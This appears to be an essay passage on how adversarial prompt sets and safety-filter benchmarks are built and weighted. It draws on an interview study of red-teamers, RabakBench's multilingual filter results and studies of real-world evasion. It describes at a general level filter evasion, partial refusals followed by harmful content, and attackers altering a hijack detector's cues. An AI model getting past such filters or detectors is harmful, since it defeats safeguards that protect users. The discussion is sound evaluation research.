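Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of adversarial prompts for language models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the results mainly reflect academic practice. Twenty participants treated the work as searching a vast space of possible prompts, and two as detecting inappropriate content. Those who described a search emphasised attack success rates, coverage and diversity, although a search alone doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

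Participants were often unsure what to count as adversarial. A prompt might work on one model but not on another, or succeed once and then fail. Some responses began with a refusal and then gave harmful content, while others answered a dangerous question with fictional instructions.

The two purposes settle some of these cases. Inconsistency makes a prompt less likely to succeed, but the attack is still possible. Whether fictional instructions count depends on how the evaluator defines success.

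Four participants had collected real interactions between people and models, which practitioners valued as authentic and rich in context. But authentic prompts are not necessarily representative. One participant who had organised attack competitions said, "You can never say this is representative", because new attacks keep appearing.

Other choices depended on what the creators considered normal. A participant who built a test about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Kaur's correction addresses this kind of redundancy.

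In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) made authenticity an explicit criterion. Their benchmark, RabakBench, tests safety filters in Singlish (an English-based Singaporean creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They took comments from local web forums and used language models to generate further Singlish texts that at least one of five filters misclassified. A human reviewer then discarded any that were nonsensical or did not fit local usage.

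A nonsensical forum comment probably conveys no harmful message, so a filter that lets it through has missed little. A text that makes sense but doesn't fit local usage can still be harmful, and a visitor or an attacker could post it. Excluding such texts is reasonable when testing how filters handle local speech, but not when testing what an attacker could get past them.

RabakBench also shows that which inputs are typical depends on the population. Tamil, for example, may be rare in a service's worldwide traffic but is common in Singapore. WildGuard, an open-source filter, had averaged 86.1% on standard English benchmarks, but on RabakBench it scored 78.9% for Singlish and 2.3% for Tamil. The score combines the share of harmful texts a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most filters also treated a common Singlish expression of frustration as a serious sign of self-harm.

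The benchmark doesn't measure how often filters fail in daily use. About 77% of its texts are unsafe, probably far more than on a normal forum, and 293 of the 1,341 Singlish texts were included because a filter misclassified them. Four of the five filters used to find those texts are among the 13 in the final comparison, which may make those four look worse than the rest.

### Discarding odd inputs or counting them equally

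Discarding odd inputs can make a filter look safer than it is, as can imposing a fluency limit. The tests built around American and Singaporean norms suggest that reviewers also disagree about which inputs are odd. Even an input that no attacker would use can expose a weakness that more ordinary inputs could exploit. For example, training detectors on impossible botnet records protected them against some feasible attacks.

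Counting every possible input equally causes a different problem, because the result then depends on how many inputs of each kind the tester happened to include. If filter A misses 1% of plain harmful messages and 50% of odd ones, while filter B misses 10% of plain ones and 5% of odd ones, the mix of messages in the test determines which filter scores better.

| Mix of test messages | Filter A misses | Filter B misses |
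|---|---|---|
| 90% plain, 10% odd | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| 10% plain, 90% odd | 45.1% | 5.5% |

Software can generate thousands of odd strings, so a careless tester could easily end up with the second mix and recommend filter B for a service whose users nearly always write plainly. Reporting results separately for plain and odd messages would show the trade-off.

Evidence about real attackers is another reason not to give all inputs equal weight. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a lack of documented cases of malicious actors using gradient-based adversarial inputs to cause harm in production systems. People who try to fool vision systems typically do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. In a survey for *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), industry employees worried most about visible but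 effective attacks, while almost all academic research prioritised changes people cannot see.

These findings support testing simple attacks first. They are a weaker reason to ignore unusual attacks, because a victim may never notice a successful evasion, and a company that does notice may not publish it.

Testing on an operator's own traffic is also only a partial test of a detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) advises security teams to check a detector's alarm threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could change the cues the detector relies on, but it did not test this case.

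A rare failure deserves more weight when it could do more harm. A spam filter that misses one strange message in a million wastes a few seconds of someone's time. But if a filter is meant to withhold instructions for a weapon, one strange message that reliably gets past it is a serious failure, even if no user has sent it yet.
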